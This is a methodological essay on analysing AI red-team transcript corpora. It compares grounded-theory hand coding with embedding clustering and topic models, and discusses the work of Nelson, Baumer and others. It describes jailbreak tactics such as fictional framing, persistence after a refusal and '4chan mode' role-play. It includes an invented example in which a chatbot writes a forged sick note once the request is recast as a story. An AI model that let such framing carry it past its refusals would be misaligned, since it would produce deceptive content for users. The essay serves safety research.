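# Clustering and hand coding of AI red-team transcripts: where the two methods agree and what each misses

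## Reading and coding transcripts, and grouping them by computer

A red-team corpus is a collection of recorded attempts, by people and programs, to make an AI model produce harmful or unwanted output. A transcript is the full text of one attempt, including the attacker's messages and the model's replies. To find out what kinds of harm and attack a corpus contains, researchers can read transcripts and label them (hand coding), or have a computer turn each transcript into numbers and group the transcripts with similar numbers (clustering).

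An invented transcript illustrates both. A user tells a chatbot that she is writing a short story about a boy who wants to miss a maths test, and asks for the sick note that the boy forges in his mother's name. The chatbot replies that it cannot help anyone deceive a school. The user answers that the boy does not exist, so nobody is deceiving anybody, and asks again for the note as he would write it. This time the chatbot writes the note, which is two polite sentences about a stomach bug.

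Someone coding by hand writes short labels in the margin. They label the first message "asking for a forged note" and "wrapping the request in a story", the second message "arguing that fiction harms nobody" and "asking again after a refusal", and the last reply "complying inside the story".

A computer can group transcripts without labels. One program converts the transcript to a list of numbers, and another puts it with the transcripts whose lists are most similar, such as those involving a false excuse for missing a shift or a fake doctor's letter. A researcher skims the group and names it "lying to schools and employers". The name is fair, but it leaves out the story that got the note written. The margin labels include the story, but labeling takes a person several minutes per transcript, and the programs can process thousands in that time.

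### What the sorting is for

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming datasets as collections of prompts or conversations designed to draw harmful or unsafe behaviour out of a model. Several of the studies that allow clusters to be compared with hand coding use one such dataset, from the AI company Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released it with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and it contains 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers. One person spending five minutes on each transcript, forty hours a week, would need about 81 weeks to read them all.

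Sorting a corpus of transcripts is useful when some of the harms are not yet on anyone's list. A company that only wants to know how often its model insults people can define an insult and count the examples. Ganguli and colleagues let reviewers attach up to two of 20 fixed tags to a transcript, but the reviewers chose "Other" so often that the team judged a fixed set of tags unlikely to be comprehensive.

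Neither method can find attacks or harms that are missing from the corpus. The crowdworkers never asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. Anthropic staff who attacked the models informally got offensive output by asking for "4chan mode", a type of role-play attack missing from the released data. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and argues that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can bring up. Clusters and codes from the same transcripts share the same gaps, so close agreement between them does not show that the corpus is complete.

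### Coding by hand

A code is a label a reader attaches to a piece of text to classify it. The most open way of making codes comes from grounded theory, a family of methods for building categories and explanations from data by repeated reading and comparison. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced grounded theory in 1967.

The work starts with open coding, in which the reader takes a few transcripts and writes down a code for anything that seems to matter, without a preset list or concern yet about overlaps. Sbaraini, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *How to do a grounded theory study*, did this with interviews about Australian dental practices. They worded codes as actions and kept them close to the speaker's own words. For example, they coded a dentist's explanation of how he chose new equipment as "talking to dental colleagues on internet sites" and "not trusting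 research that comes with commercial products".

While coding, the reader also uses constant comparison, checking each new passage against passages that already have the same code, and each code against similar codes. For example, the user in the next transcript might falsely claim to be a school secretary who needs a sample sick note. The existing code "wrapping the request in a story" doesn't fit, because the user is lying about who they are and hasn't invented a character. So the reader creates a new code, "claiming a role that justifies the request", and checks whether it applies to any earlier transcripts.

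As codes accumulate, the reader merges them into broader categories. Sbaraini and colleagues grouped the dentist's remarks under "seeking out evidence", then placed that in a category about how dentists make sense of evidence and construct knowledge. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who attack language models. Open coding produced 265 overlapping tags on more than 2,000 highlighted passages. They grouped the tags into 16 categories and a leftover group (axial coding), then went back to the interviews to decide what the final categories should contain (selective coding). The finished theory has 12 strategies and 35 techniques of attack. It is based on what attackers said about their work and sometimes demonstrated, not on a corpus of transcripts.

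A finished corpus limits how fully a reader can apply grounded theory. Grounded theorists normally begin analysing while they are still collecting data, and choose their next interviews to fill gaps in the theory. A reader of old transcripts can choose what to read next but cannot ask the attacker anything. In *Comparing Grounded Theory and Topic Modeling*, Baumer, Mimno and colleagues (2017) had a fixed set of survey answers, so they said only that their reading followed the principles of grounded theory.

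Once the categories stop changing, the reader writes a codebook, which lists the codes with their definitions and the rules for applying them. *Team Based Qualitative Analysis-Macqueen*, by kksgandhi, lists the six parts that MacQueen and colleagues gave every entry: the code, a brief definition, a full definition, when to use it, when not to use it, and examples. The code "fictional framing", for instance, might be used when the user presents the harmful content as the words or deeds of an invented character, but not when the user only lies about their own identity. The sick note would be the example.

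The next step is double coding, in which two or more people apply the codebook to the same transcripts independently, compare results and revise the definitions that caused disagreement. *Computational Grounded Theory* (Nelson, 2017) describes the usual arrangement in sociology, where a researcher writes the codebook and trains assistants to use it, and a score for their agreement shows whether the coding is fit to analyse. Nelson objects that the categories depend on the researcher's judgement, that a new team can hardly repeat the coding, and that the procedure takes so long that most of a large corpus goes unread.

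"Coding" can mean building codes from the data or applying an existing list. Ganguli and colleagues mainly applied a list. The team drew up 20 tags from published taxonomies of harm, industry guidelines for content moderation and a reading of the 100 most harmful conversations, and reviewers then chose from those tags. Among the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, one fixed 22 categories in advance, while another grouped existing interactions and arrived at six types of risk. Comparing clusters with an applied list shows whether a computer recovers categories that people already had in mind. To test whether a reader and a computer discover the same categories, the reader must build codes from the same transcripts that the computer clusters.

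### Measuring agreement between readers

The plain percentage of matching labels overstates agreement when a code is rare, because two readers who almost always answer "no" will match most of the time whatever they are reading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers go through 100 transcripts and decide for each whether it contains fictional framing.

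| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 15 | 5 |
| First reader: no | 10 | 70 |

The two readers agree on 85 of the 100 transcripts, so observed agreement is 0.85. The first reader answers "yes" 20 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say "yes" in 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of cases and both "no" in 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so chance agreement is 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Kappa gives a better picture of their agreement here, because at least one reader saw fictional framing in 30 transcripts and both saw it in only 15.

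A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. UCSB Research Data Services' *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 fair, from 0.61 to 0.80 moderate, and above 0.81 strong, but such bands are conventions. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among several raters. Ganguli and colleagues got a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 for four people who rated the success of each attack on a five-point scale.

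McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) write in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* that how, and even whether, qualitative researchers should establish reliability is often debated. The case for a reliability score seems strong when people are applying a finished codebook, since their labels will be counted. When people are still building codes, a disagreement may be especially useful because it points to a definition that needs splitting. Feffer and colleagues took that view when coding red-teaming instructions, and treated disagreements as something to discuss rather than as measurement error.

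### From texts to numbers to groups

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts a model treats as similar lie close together. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025), for example, uses 1,536 numbers for each text, scaled so that their squares add up to one. A person usually cannot interpret any single number on its own.

The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The example below uses two made-up numbers per text. Each list has length 1, so the division isn't needed.

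| Request | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A forged sick note, for a boy in a story | (0.8, 0.6) |
| A false excuse for missing a shift | (0.6, 0.8) |
| A cruel nickname for a neighbour | (0.6, −0.8) |
| A rude rhyme about a colleague, for a character in a play | (0.8, −0.6) |

The sick note and the false excuse have a cosine similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The sick note and the nickname have a similarity of 0. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so both measures rank a text's neighbours in the same order.

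A clustering algorithm groups texts that are close together. K-means is the textbook example, and Stanford NLP describes the procedure. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm picks k texts at random as starting centres. It assigns every text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned texts, and repeats both steps until a stopping rule is met, usually that nothing changes. The aim is to minimize the sum of the squared distances between texts and their centres.

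With k = 2, an unlucky start might use the sick note and the false excuse as the two centres. The nickname is nearer the sick note (squared distance 2.00, against 2.56 to the excuse), and so is the rhyme (1.44 against 2.00). The first round puts these three texts in one group and leaves the excuse alone. The centre of the larger group moves to the average of its members, about (0.73, −0.27). The sick note is now at a squared distance of 0.76 from its own centre and only 0.08 from the excuse, so it joins the excuse's group. The centres move to (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), and no text changes group after that. One group holds the two deceptions and the other the two insults. With thousands of texts, the algorithm does not always recover from a bad start, so researchers commonly run it several times.

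K-means puts every text in exactly one group. HDBSCAN instead finds the number of groups from how densely the texts are packed, and leaves outliers ungrouped. UMAP reduces each embedding to fewer numbers before clustering. The package BERTopic runs UMAP and then HDBSCAN, and lists typical words for each group.

Some texts belong in more than one group. Lecture slides from Birkbeck give the example of a pair of sneakers, which belongs under both sports apparel and shoes. A topic model allows for this. As Baumer and colleagues explain, it treats a topic as a probability distribution over words and a text as a mixture of topics. In their material, a topic about guilt would give high probability to "felt", "guilty", "disappointed" and "bad". The sick-note transcript might come out as mostly a topic of school and illness, with a good share of storytelling and a little apology. Unlike k-means,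 a topic model provides a list of typical words for every theme and a measure of how much of each theme a text contains. But the standard model ignores word order, treating each text as an unordered bag of words. In a transcript, that erases who was speaking, so a user's demand for a lie and a chatbot's refusal to tell one can look much the same.

### What a person still decides

The researcher has to decide whether one text means the whole transcript, the attacker's messages alone or just the opening request. Embedding the whole sick-note exchange includes the chatbot's refusal, while using only the opening request leaves out the argument that changed the answer. Topic models are also sensitive to this choice, as Baumer and colleagues point out, and to which common words the researcher removes first.

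Wording can also affect an embedding. *One note in three* (2026) sorts errors in medical notes written by AI scribes. Before embedding each error description, the researchers prefixed it with "Failure mode described in this analysis:" to pull the embedding towards the type of failure and away from the medical topic. Someone who wanted clusters of attack methods might try a similar prefix, though it isn't guaranteed to work.

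The choice of embedding model also affects how texts are grouped. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists the standard clustering tests, which check whether a model's embeddings group scientific papers, forum posts or news articles by field or theme. Because these tests measure grouping by subject, a high score is little evidence that a model will group texts by how somebody asks for something.

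Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026), in *TRACE*, tested how much such choices change the result by clustering about 2,250 descriptions of work practices from software engineering and security research into 56 activities. When they changed the number of clusters, between 70.5 and 72.7 per cent of the assignments stayed the same, and when they changed the embedding model, 65.7 per cent did. Restarting from new random centres, with nothing else changed, preserved about 71 per cent, so more than a quarter of the items moved. Those texts were not attacks, and a corpus with sharper divisions might cluster more consistently, but a single run is still weak evidence of where any one transcript belongs.

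Finally, a person has to name the groups, because k-means returns membership lists and centres, and a topic model returns words. The name can suggest that a group is more uniform than it is. *One note in three* reports 17 clusters, and in each of them fewer than 60 per cent of the members shared one place in the study's own scheme of failures. The median was 30 per cent. Nelson's computational grounded theory addresses this by making reading a formal stage of the work, in which a person refines the patterns a computer has detected before a further computation tests them.

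### Subject and tactic

The subject of an attack is the harm it asks for, and the tactic is how the attacker tries to get it. In the sick-note transcript, the subject is a forged document and the tactic is fictional framing, with some persistence after the refusal. Subject and tactic vary independently, since an attacker can use a story to ask for an insult or a poison as easily as a sick note. Existing schemes tend to favour one or the other. Most of Anthropic's tags name subjects, such as "Bullying & harassment", while the strategies that Inie and colleagues found are tactics. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, separate the two by placing each published attack in a grid of the attacker's target against the technique.

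The four toy requests show how a comparison can mislead when clusters and codes sort by different features. K-means grouped the sick note with the false excuse, and the nickname with the rhyme. A reader coding tactics would pair the sick note with the rhyme, because both use a fictional framing, and would pair the two direct requests. The embeddings reflect this framing slightly, since the first number is 0.8 for the two fictional requests and 0.6 for the others. But the second number, which separates deceptions from insults, varies far more, so the k-means clusters follow that difference instead. Each grouping is correct by its own criterion, yet they agree on only two of the four texts, whichever way one matches up the groups. With two groups of equal size, this is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero.

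## Computational grounded theory and its critics

Nelson wants an analysis of texts to meet three standards. Repeating it should give the same result, two informed analysts should interpret that result in similar ways, and an outsider with the data and a description of the steps should be able to redo it. She argues that unaided hand coding is slow and does badly on all three. Researchers tend to find the categories they expected and can miss others when a text is complicated. They also struggle to explain why a text received one code and not another, which makes the coding hard for readers to judge. Even one person has difficulty coding the same article the same way twice.

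Laura Nelson's "Computational Grounded Theory," published online in 2017 and in print in 2020, describes a method with three steps. In pattern detection, a computer reduces the texts to lists of words or groups of documents, and the researcher looks for patterns in them. In pattern refinement, the researcher reads documents the computer has picked out and corrects or adds to the patterns. In pattern confirmation, the researcher turns each pattern into something a computer can measure and checks whether it holds across the whole corpus. Researchers can repeat the first two steps as often as they find useful.

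### The three steps on a historical corpus

Nelson's example is women's movements in the United States. She argues that their politics depended more on the city than on the period, whereas historians usually treat the first wave (early 1800s to 1920) and the second (1964 to the early 1980s) as politically distinct. Her corpus has about a million words, or just over 1,000 pages, from four organisations. Hull House in Chicago and Heterodoxy in New York represent the first wave, and the Chicago Women's Liberation Union and Redstockings in New York represent the second.

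She began pattern detection with a difference of proportions, which subtracts a word's share of one text from its share of another. She explains it with two imaginary documents of 750 words each. The word "about" occurs 100 times in the first and 95 times in the second, or 13.3 and 12.7 per cent, a difference of only 0.6 points. "Suffrage" occurs 50 times in the first and 5 times in the second, or 6.7 and 0.7 per cent, a difference of 6 points. Although "suffrage" is the rarer word, it distinguishes the two documents much better.

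She then ran structural topic models, which can use facts about each document, such as its date. She tried 20, 30, 40 and 50 topics. The 20-topic model put car maintenance and sexually transmitted infections into one topic, and the 50-topic model split the classes at Hull House across three topics. She chose 40 because those topics were distinct but still general enough for her purposes.

Nelson noticed in the word lists that the New York words were often abstract, such as "history" and "liberation", while the Chicago words tended to name things people can experience directly, such as "hospital" and "school". The contrast appeared in both waves. She had not seen it when reading the texts sentence by sentence.

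For pattern refinement, she sorted the documents by the weight a topic model gave them for each topic. She read the top ten for each of the 12 leading topics and representative documents from the rest. From this reading, she interpreted the word lists politically. The Chicago organisations identified practical needs, such as childcare or legal advice, and either met them themselves or lobbied the state to do so. Hull House, for instance, ran three shower baths in its basement, which helped make the case for Chicago's first public bath-house. The New York writers started from the experiences of individual women and generalised to claims about social structures. While reading, she also noticed a new pattern in which the New York texts mentioned individuals more often and the Chicago texts mentioned organisations more often.

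She used three measures for pattern confirmation. The first used WordNet, a database of relations between English words, with paths from specific words to general ones. "Chair" is nine steps from the most general term and "furniture" is seven, so "chair" counts as more specific. The New York texts were 1.1 per cent more general than the Chicago texts on this scale. The second measure used a dictionary of almost 40,000 words that people had rated for concreteness, and the New York texts were 6 per cent more abstract by these ratings. Both differences were statistically significant but modest. The same two measures gave differences of 3 and 16 per cent between a work by Kant on ethics and the Wikipedia page on Germany. For the third measure, a program that recognises names counted 2,775 individuals and 1,799 organisations in the New York texts, against 3,421 individuals and 5,567 organisations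 in the Chicago texts.

The count of names is the most persuasive result, because the balance reverses between the cities. But all three tests use the same million words in which Nelson found the patterns. The tests show that she described those texts correctly and was not misled by a few memorable passages. Only new texts could show whether other women's organisations in the two cities wrote the same way.

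In her paper, Nelson describes the entire analysis as easily and quickly reproducible, but in the notes to her published code and data she puts the reproducible share at around 90 per cent. Some of the texts are still under copyright, so she released them with the words in alphabetical order. Researchers can run the topic models on these versions, but they need the full texts to recognise names or do the deep reading, and she invites them to email her for those. Even with the full texts, a second reader could select exactly the same documents and interpret them differently.

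### Three disputed assumptions

Carlsen and Ralund (2022), in *Computational grounded theory revisited*, object that this approach lets the computer lead. They argue that it relies on three unwarranted assumptions:

- Unsupervised models, which group texts without labelled examples, return natural clusters of meaning.
- A researcher can understand the texts with limited immersion in them.
- Indirect validation is enough to ensure unbiased and precise measurement.

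Nelson rejects the idea of natural clusters. She writes that there are hundreds of reasonable ways to group a single corpus, that no objective method can identify the best one, and that researchers should judge a model by how much it helps them. She chose 40 topics on that basis. But she relies on the topics more heavily when she selects quotations. She argues that the Hull House passage is representative because 98 per cent of its words belong to a topic that makes up 28 per cent of Hull House's writing. This argument works only if the topic is a meaningful unit and not just a product of the grouping she chose.

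Nelson's later work gives the critics some support. In *The Future of Coding*, Nelson, Burk and colleagues (2018) tested clustering and topic models on 1,253 news-magazine articles already hand-coded for mentions of economic inequality. By statistical measures, k-means produced its most distinct groups with 18 clusters, but none was clearly about inequality. A 30-cluster version had an inequality cluster, but it contained only 42 articles and had a recall of 0.14, meaning that it included 14 per cent of the articles coders had marked as explicitly mentioning inequality. A structural topic model with 60 topics reached a recall of 0.45. The test was hard because coders had marked any mention of inequality, even in articles about something else, but it shows that a theme running through texts on many subjects may never get its own cluster.

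The objection about limited immersion seems stronger. Nelson says guided reading lets researchers interpret any amount of text without reading it all. But one person can read 1,000 pages, and she had read the texts closely herself, so her example cannot show that the top documents alone would have been enough. Sorting by topic weight can also give a very narrow selection. In the sample she prints for the topic "movement history", all ten top documents are pieces of a single Redstockings article, "The Power of History". She mentions in a note that researchers can deliberately choose an outlier as a counterexample, but her example doesn't include one.

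A measurement can be validated directly, by comparing it with people's judgements of the same thing, or indirectly, by measuring something that ought to go along with it. Nelson used an indirect check to show that the two cities had different "political logics": she measured abstract words and names. Writers who generalise from women's experiences would probably use abstract words, but so would theorists with different politics. For a direct check, people would have read a random sample of documents and decided which logic each one followed, and their answers would have been compared with the scores. Nelson describes something close to this, in which researchers hand-code a random sample and train a program to code the rest, but she did not use it in her example, and she notes that hand coding is difficult to reproduce. The criticism therefore applies to her example more than to the framework.

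Carlsen and Ralund propose computer-assisted analysis instead, which they consider closer to the principles of grounded theory and ethnography. *Internet-Mediated Digital Informal Learning Portfolios in STEM Higher Education* (2026), a study of online advice communities, summarises their argument that unsupervised algorithms should not be expected to produce coherent categories on their own, so people have to direct and evaluate every computational step. The software might be the same as Nelson's, but in her framework a model produces the first patterns and a person revises them, whereas in a computer-assisted study a person who already knows the texts decides what the computer should look for. For example, the computer might search for more instances of a code the reader has created, and count them once the reader has checked that it identifies the code correctly.

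Friese (2026), a sociologist at the London School of Economics who trained in grounded theory, makes a more basic objection. Friese disputes the claim in computational grounded theory that grounded theory has always aimed to "measure" meaning. Measurement may help with interpretation, but the two have different goals. If Friese is right, a confirmation step can establish how common a pattern is without settling what it means.

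### Hand coding before the model

In *A Novel, Human-in-the-Loop Computational Grounded Theory Framework for Big Social Data*, Alqazlan, Fang and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that involves people in every phase. They fault earlier frameworks, including Nelson's, for lacking an initial exploration of the data, an outside check on the topics, and theoretical sampling, in which the researcher gathers further data to fill gaps in a category. They tested their framework on about 52,000 Reddit posts and comments from 18 forums where online tutors discuss their work.

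In the first phase, the researchers hand-coded about 160 posts line by line into 15 codes. They then ran two topic models on the whole corpus, one with 13 topics and one with 17, to see whether the same themes came up. Together, the models recovered 12 of 13 codes. They missed discussions of Covid-19 but found a topic on bank transfers and fees that the hand coding had not.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because neither model matched more than ten codes by itself and the researchers had left two of their 15 codes out of the comparison. Those two, "Sharing experiences and feelings" and "Seeking and providing help and advice", describe the purpose of a post, and the researchers did not expect a topic model to find them. Many tactics in a red-team corpus could be just as hard to find.

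The second phase uses a query-driven topic model, which builds topics around words that a person supplies. For most topics, the researchers took the words from the earlier models and removed irrelevant ones. For Covid-19, they proposed "pandemic", "Covid-19" and "lockdown". The model returned 14 main topics and 62 subtopics. Three journalists each spent about 15 hours reading five posts per topic and judging whether the posts belonged together and whether each subtopic fitted its main topic. They rated 42 of the 76 topics and subtopics coherent. The researchers dropped 21 that were incoherent, were unrelated to their main topic or left the journalists in complete disagreement.

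The journalists' Fleiss's kappa was only 0.21 to 0.38, depending on the task and the round. Alqazlan and colleagues considered this acceptable, partly because at least two of the three journalists agreed in 97 per cent of the annotations. But the coherence scale had only three ratings, so at least two of three people choosing at random would agree about 78 per cent of the time.

In the third phase, the researchers coded the top ten posts from each of the 55 remaining topics line by line, a total of 550 posts, or about 1 per cent of the corpus. They concluded that the tutors' main concern was staying financially afloat, and that they dealt with it by persisting, for example by working on several platforms at once or helping one another on Reddit. To find out whether this help benefited newcomers, the researchers used a program that labels emotions to find 50 posts expressing gratitude and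 50 expressing realisation. These posts led them to add a code, "Realising", for tutors who had come to understand the platforms better. Posts selected for gratitude will come from people who found the help useful, so the sample shows that some tutors benefited but not how many.

This framework involves closer coding and an earlier check of the topics than Nelson's, but it has no equivalent of her confirmation step. Alqazlan and colleagues accept that the usual quantitative methods cannot validate their final theory. A study could combine the two frameworks by hand-coding a sample before running any model and testing the resulting patterns at the end.

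### Versions that use language models

Alqazlan and colleagues did their research before large language models became available, and they expect their framework to accommodate newer tools. Other recent studies differ in how much of the interpretation they automate. *LOGOS* (2025) automates the whole process, using language models to draw up a codebook from raw text and apply it to new text. *Neo-Grounded Theory* (2025) combines embedding clusters with several language-model agents, and credits its new insights to the interaction between computer and researcher. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), researchers used a model to organise and retrieve evidence but built the theory by hand. They kept a record tracing every quotation to its source, and they acknowledge that another team could have developed the theory differently.

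In *Updating “The Future of Coding”*, Than, Fan and colleagues (2025), including Nelson, found that language models matched hand coding nearly as well as earlier programs trained on hand-coded examples. This could reduce the work of direct validation, because a model could label a whole corpus after researchers had checked its labels on a sample. Problems remain with reproducibility, bias and sensitivity to prompt wording, according to a review of text-analysis methods that Linköping University (2026) announced in May.

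### The three steps on a red-team corpus

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 transcripts. For the first step, pattern detection, she clusters the attackers' messages and compares the words in successful and unsuccessful attacks. In a cluster about lying to schools and employers, the successful attacks use "story" and "character" unusually often, which suggests that fictional framing works. If she stops after naming the clusters and reporting their sizes, she has completed only this first step, even if she looked at a few transcripts to choose the names. Nelson also looked at representative documents to name her topics, but she did the deep reading afterwards.

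For pattern refinement, the researcher reads typical transcripts from the cluster, some from its edges, outliers, and successful attacks that never mention a story. She might find that many attackers turn to fiction only after a refusal. She could then revise the pattern to say that, after a refusal, moving the request into fiction works better than repeating it. The word lists could not have shown this, because it depends on the order of the messages.

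Confirmation requires a test that the pattern could fail. The researcher writes codebook entries for the two responses to a refusal and draws transcripts she did not use in the first two steps, because counting "story" again in the same transcripts would mostly repeat the original discovery. Two people label what each attacker did after the first refusal, without seeing the model's next reply, and someone else labels whether the model then complied. Rerunning the clustering could not replace this labeling, because getting the same clusters again would only show that the clustering is stable. The table gives invented results for 200 transcripts.

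| Type of request | Attacker moved it into fiction | Attacker repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 35 of 70 succeeded (50%) | 15 of 30 succeeded (50%) |
| Serious | 1 of 10 succeeded (10%) | 9 of 90 succeeded (10%) |
| All | 36 of 80 succeeded (45%) | 24 of 120 succeeded (20%) |

Fiction and repetition succeeded equally often within each type of request, mild or serious. Fiction's overall success rate, shown in the bottom row, is more than twice as high only because attackers used it mostly for mild requests, which succeeded more often whatever the tactic. The researcher would have to give up the claim that fiction works better, though she could still report that attackers used it mainly for mild requests.

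## One set of texts analysed both ways: the Facebook survey study

In Nelson's three steps, the person and the computer work on the same patterns, so a study that follows those steps cannot show what either would have found alone. Baumer and colleagues kept the two separate. Some of them analysed survey answers about giving up Facebook using the principles of grounded theory, others ran a topic model on the same survey, and the two groups compared results only when both had finished. The answers don't involve attacks, but the study is still relevant to red-team transcripts because it shows what each method found without the other.

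The answers came from 99 Days of Freedom, a campaign by the Dutch advertising firm Just that encouraged people to stay off Facebook for 99 days. The firm surveyed participants after 33, 66 and 99 days, and 5,245 of them agreed to share their answers with researchers. Of these, 1,095 had gone back to Facebook early. The survey asked them how they felt about returning and how their friends had reacted. Their answers provided enough text for a topic model but were still few enough for people to read in full.

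### The readers' themes

Two researchers, one leading and one supporting, read the answers repeatedly and wrote memos on how their themes were connected. They ended up with five:

- **Triggers for returning.** Something brought people back, such as work, a birth or a death.
- **Social reconnection and communicative necessity.** People missed their friends, or had no other way to reach them.
- **Morality.** People felt guilty or weak, and often excused themselves by saying how briefly they had logged in.
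- **Renegotiating use.** Some returned on stricter terms, for example without the phone app, while others felt addicted again.
- **Friends' reactions.** Some friends never noticed the absence, and others complained of a broken promise.

The researchers then combined the themes into one account of people's sense of control over their own behaviour. Someone who "had" to return for work has lost some control, and someone who gives up the phone app has gained some. A friend who complains is treating the return as a flaw in the person's character.

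### The computer's topics

The other group used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model that Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced. LDA treats each text as if a random process had generated it. The process first draws a mixture of topics for the text, say 70 per cent guilt and 30 per cent keeping in touch. For each word, it then picks a topic in those proportions and draws a word from that topic's distribution over words. If "guilty" has a probability of 0.05 in the guilt topic and 0.001 in the other, the chance that any given word in this text is "guilty" is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 0.035.

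The software infers, from the words alone, the topics and mixtures that could have produced the texts. Baumer and colleagues used a version that starts with random topics and goes through the texts thousands of times, updating the topic of each word in turn. Words that often occur in the same texts tend to end up in the same topic.

The topics this procedure produces may not mean anything to a reader. Blei and colleagues use the word "topics" to appeal to intuitions about text, but they make no epistemological claims for them beyond their use in representing probabilities of words. Any resemblance between the topics and the readers' themes would therefore be a real finding.

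The topic-modelling group treated each answer as a separate text, which gave them 2,190 texts. They removed a small set of very common words, such as "the" and "and", tried topic counts from 5 to 30, and chose ten. They interpreted each topic by looking at its 25 most probable words and then reading the 50 answers in which it was most prominent.

| Topic | Some of its probable words, or the reason for setting it aside |
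|---|---|
| 1. Positive response from friends | back, happy, missed, glad |
| 2. Necessary for communication | contact, family, touch, needed |
| 3. No reaction | don't, care, notice, anything |
| 4. Brief, focused, guilty return | only, just, check, minutes |
| 5. Negative emotions | felt, guilty, disappointed, myself |
| 6. Set aside | Words from other languages, mostly Spanish, Portuguese and Dutch |
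| 7. Stories, obliged return, immediate reaction | she, her, death, wedding |
| 8. Positive emotions, changed use | now, less, more, use |
| 9. Set aside | Remarks about a confusing survey instruction and a grammatical error |
| 10. Set aside | Changed drastically between runs |

Topic 6 shows that the two groups worked on slightly different texts. The readers had removed answers in other languages by hand, but the topic modellers evidently had not. The topic modellers also tested the topics' stability by running the model from ten random starts. Topic 10 failed this test, while the other topics reappeared in every run with small variations.

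Topic 7 was the hardest to interpret from its words. Its typical answers are much longer than the rest and tell small stories, more often about a death or an illness than a wedding. The model seems to have grouped them partly by how people wrote, since stories about other people contain many pronouns.

Baumer and colleagues discarded three topics out of ten, a much smaller share than in Pew Research Center's *Are topic models reliable or useful?* (2021). Pew's researchers began with 92 refined topics that looked coherent, but after extensive exploratory coding of how people had used the words, they had to abandon 61 as too vague, jumbled or hard to interpret. Baumer and colleagues read each topic's most typical answers, which are the most likely to make a topic look coherent, so they might have discarded more topics if they had also read weaker examples.

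### Matching topics with themes

Baumer and colleagues compared the seven remaining topics with the themes in a grid, after splitting communicative necessity and social reconnection into separate columns. They described a resemblance in 13 of the 42 cells. Every theme matched at least one topic, and every topic matched at least one theme. Part of the grid looks like this, in paraphrase:

| Topic | Triggers for returning | Morality | Renegotiating use |
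|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Brief, focused, guilty return | Needing to look something up | Guilt, excused by brevity | |
| 5. Negative emotions | | Guilt and letting oneself down | Addiction as a loss of control |
| 8. Positive emotions, changed use | | | More self-control |

Baumer and colleagues call this pattern of overlap between topics and themes "two-to-two". Topic 4 falls partly under the theme of triggers and partly under morality. Morality also covers part of topic 5, which falls partly under renegotiating use as well. Neither list subdivides the other, so relabelling the topics would not produce the themes.

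Baumer and colleagues also found that the topics were slightly less abstract than the themes. Topics 2, 4 and 7 each contain a kind of trigger (needing to reach someone, needing a piece of information, and a major event in somebody's life), but no topic covers triggers in general. This is probably because answers about a work page, a distant relative and a funeral share few words, while a reader connects them by seeing that each one gave somebody a reason to return. They therefore compare topics to the categories that a grounded theorist later groups into themes. *Theme and Topic* (2022) puts topics a little higher, at about the level of the themes in thematic analysis, a related method that usually doesn't produce a full theory.

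The number of topics affects how broad each one is, but asking for fewer would probably not have produced the readers' themes. Merging topics 2, 4 and 7 would put the triggers in one topic, but that topic would also include the guilt from topic 4 and the friends' welcomes from topic 7.

The overlap is impressive for a method that ignores word order, but two features of the study made it easier to find. The authors judged the resemblances themselves while looking at both sets of results, and a partial resemblance was enough to fill a cell. The survey also asked directly about friends' reactions, and the topic model treated each reply to that question as a separate text, so both analyses were likely to find that subject.

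### Why the study has no agreement score

Baumer and colleagues did not calculate kappa or any similar score. They argue that it would not be meaningful, because no theme and topic describe exactly the same thing. An invented set of 100 answers shows the problem:

| Content of the answer | Number | Morality theme | Topic 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, excused by a brief visit | 20 | yes | no |
| Guilt at letting oneself down | 20 | yes | yes |
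| Addiction, without guilt | 20 | no | yes |
| Friends' reactions | 40 | no | no |

The theme and the topic agree on 60 of the 100 answers, and chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17. That would be a very poor score for two people applying the same codebook, but neither analysis has misclassified any answers.

Baumer and colleagues add that grounded theorists working on the same data rarely, if ever, measure agreement passage by passage. They look for agreement on the basic themes instead. *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* (2024) argues that there may be no correct answer at the open coding stage, so a score that assumes one does not suit the work. It proposes four team-based measures that do not need a correct answer.

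The argument is convincing as it applies to kappa, but readers of the Facebook study still have to rely on the authors' judgement of which themes and topics are similar. Counting the answers that each theme shared with each topic would have shown the overlap without treating either the themes or the topics as correct.

### What each analysis cost

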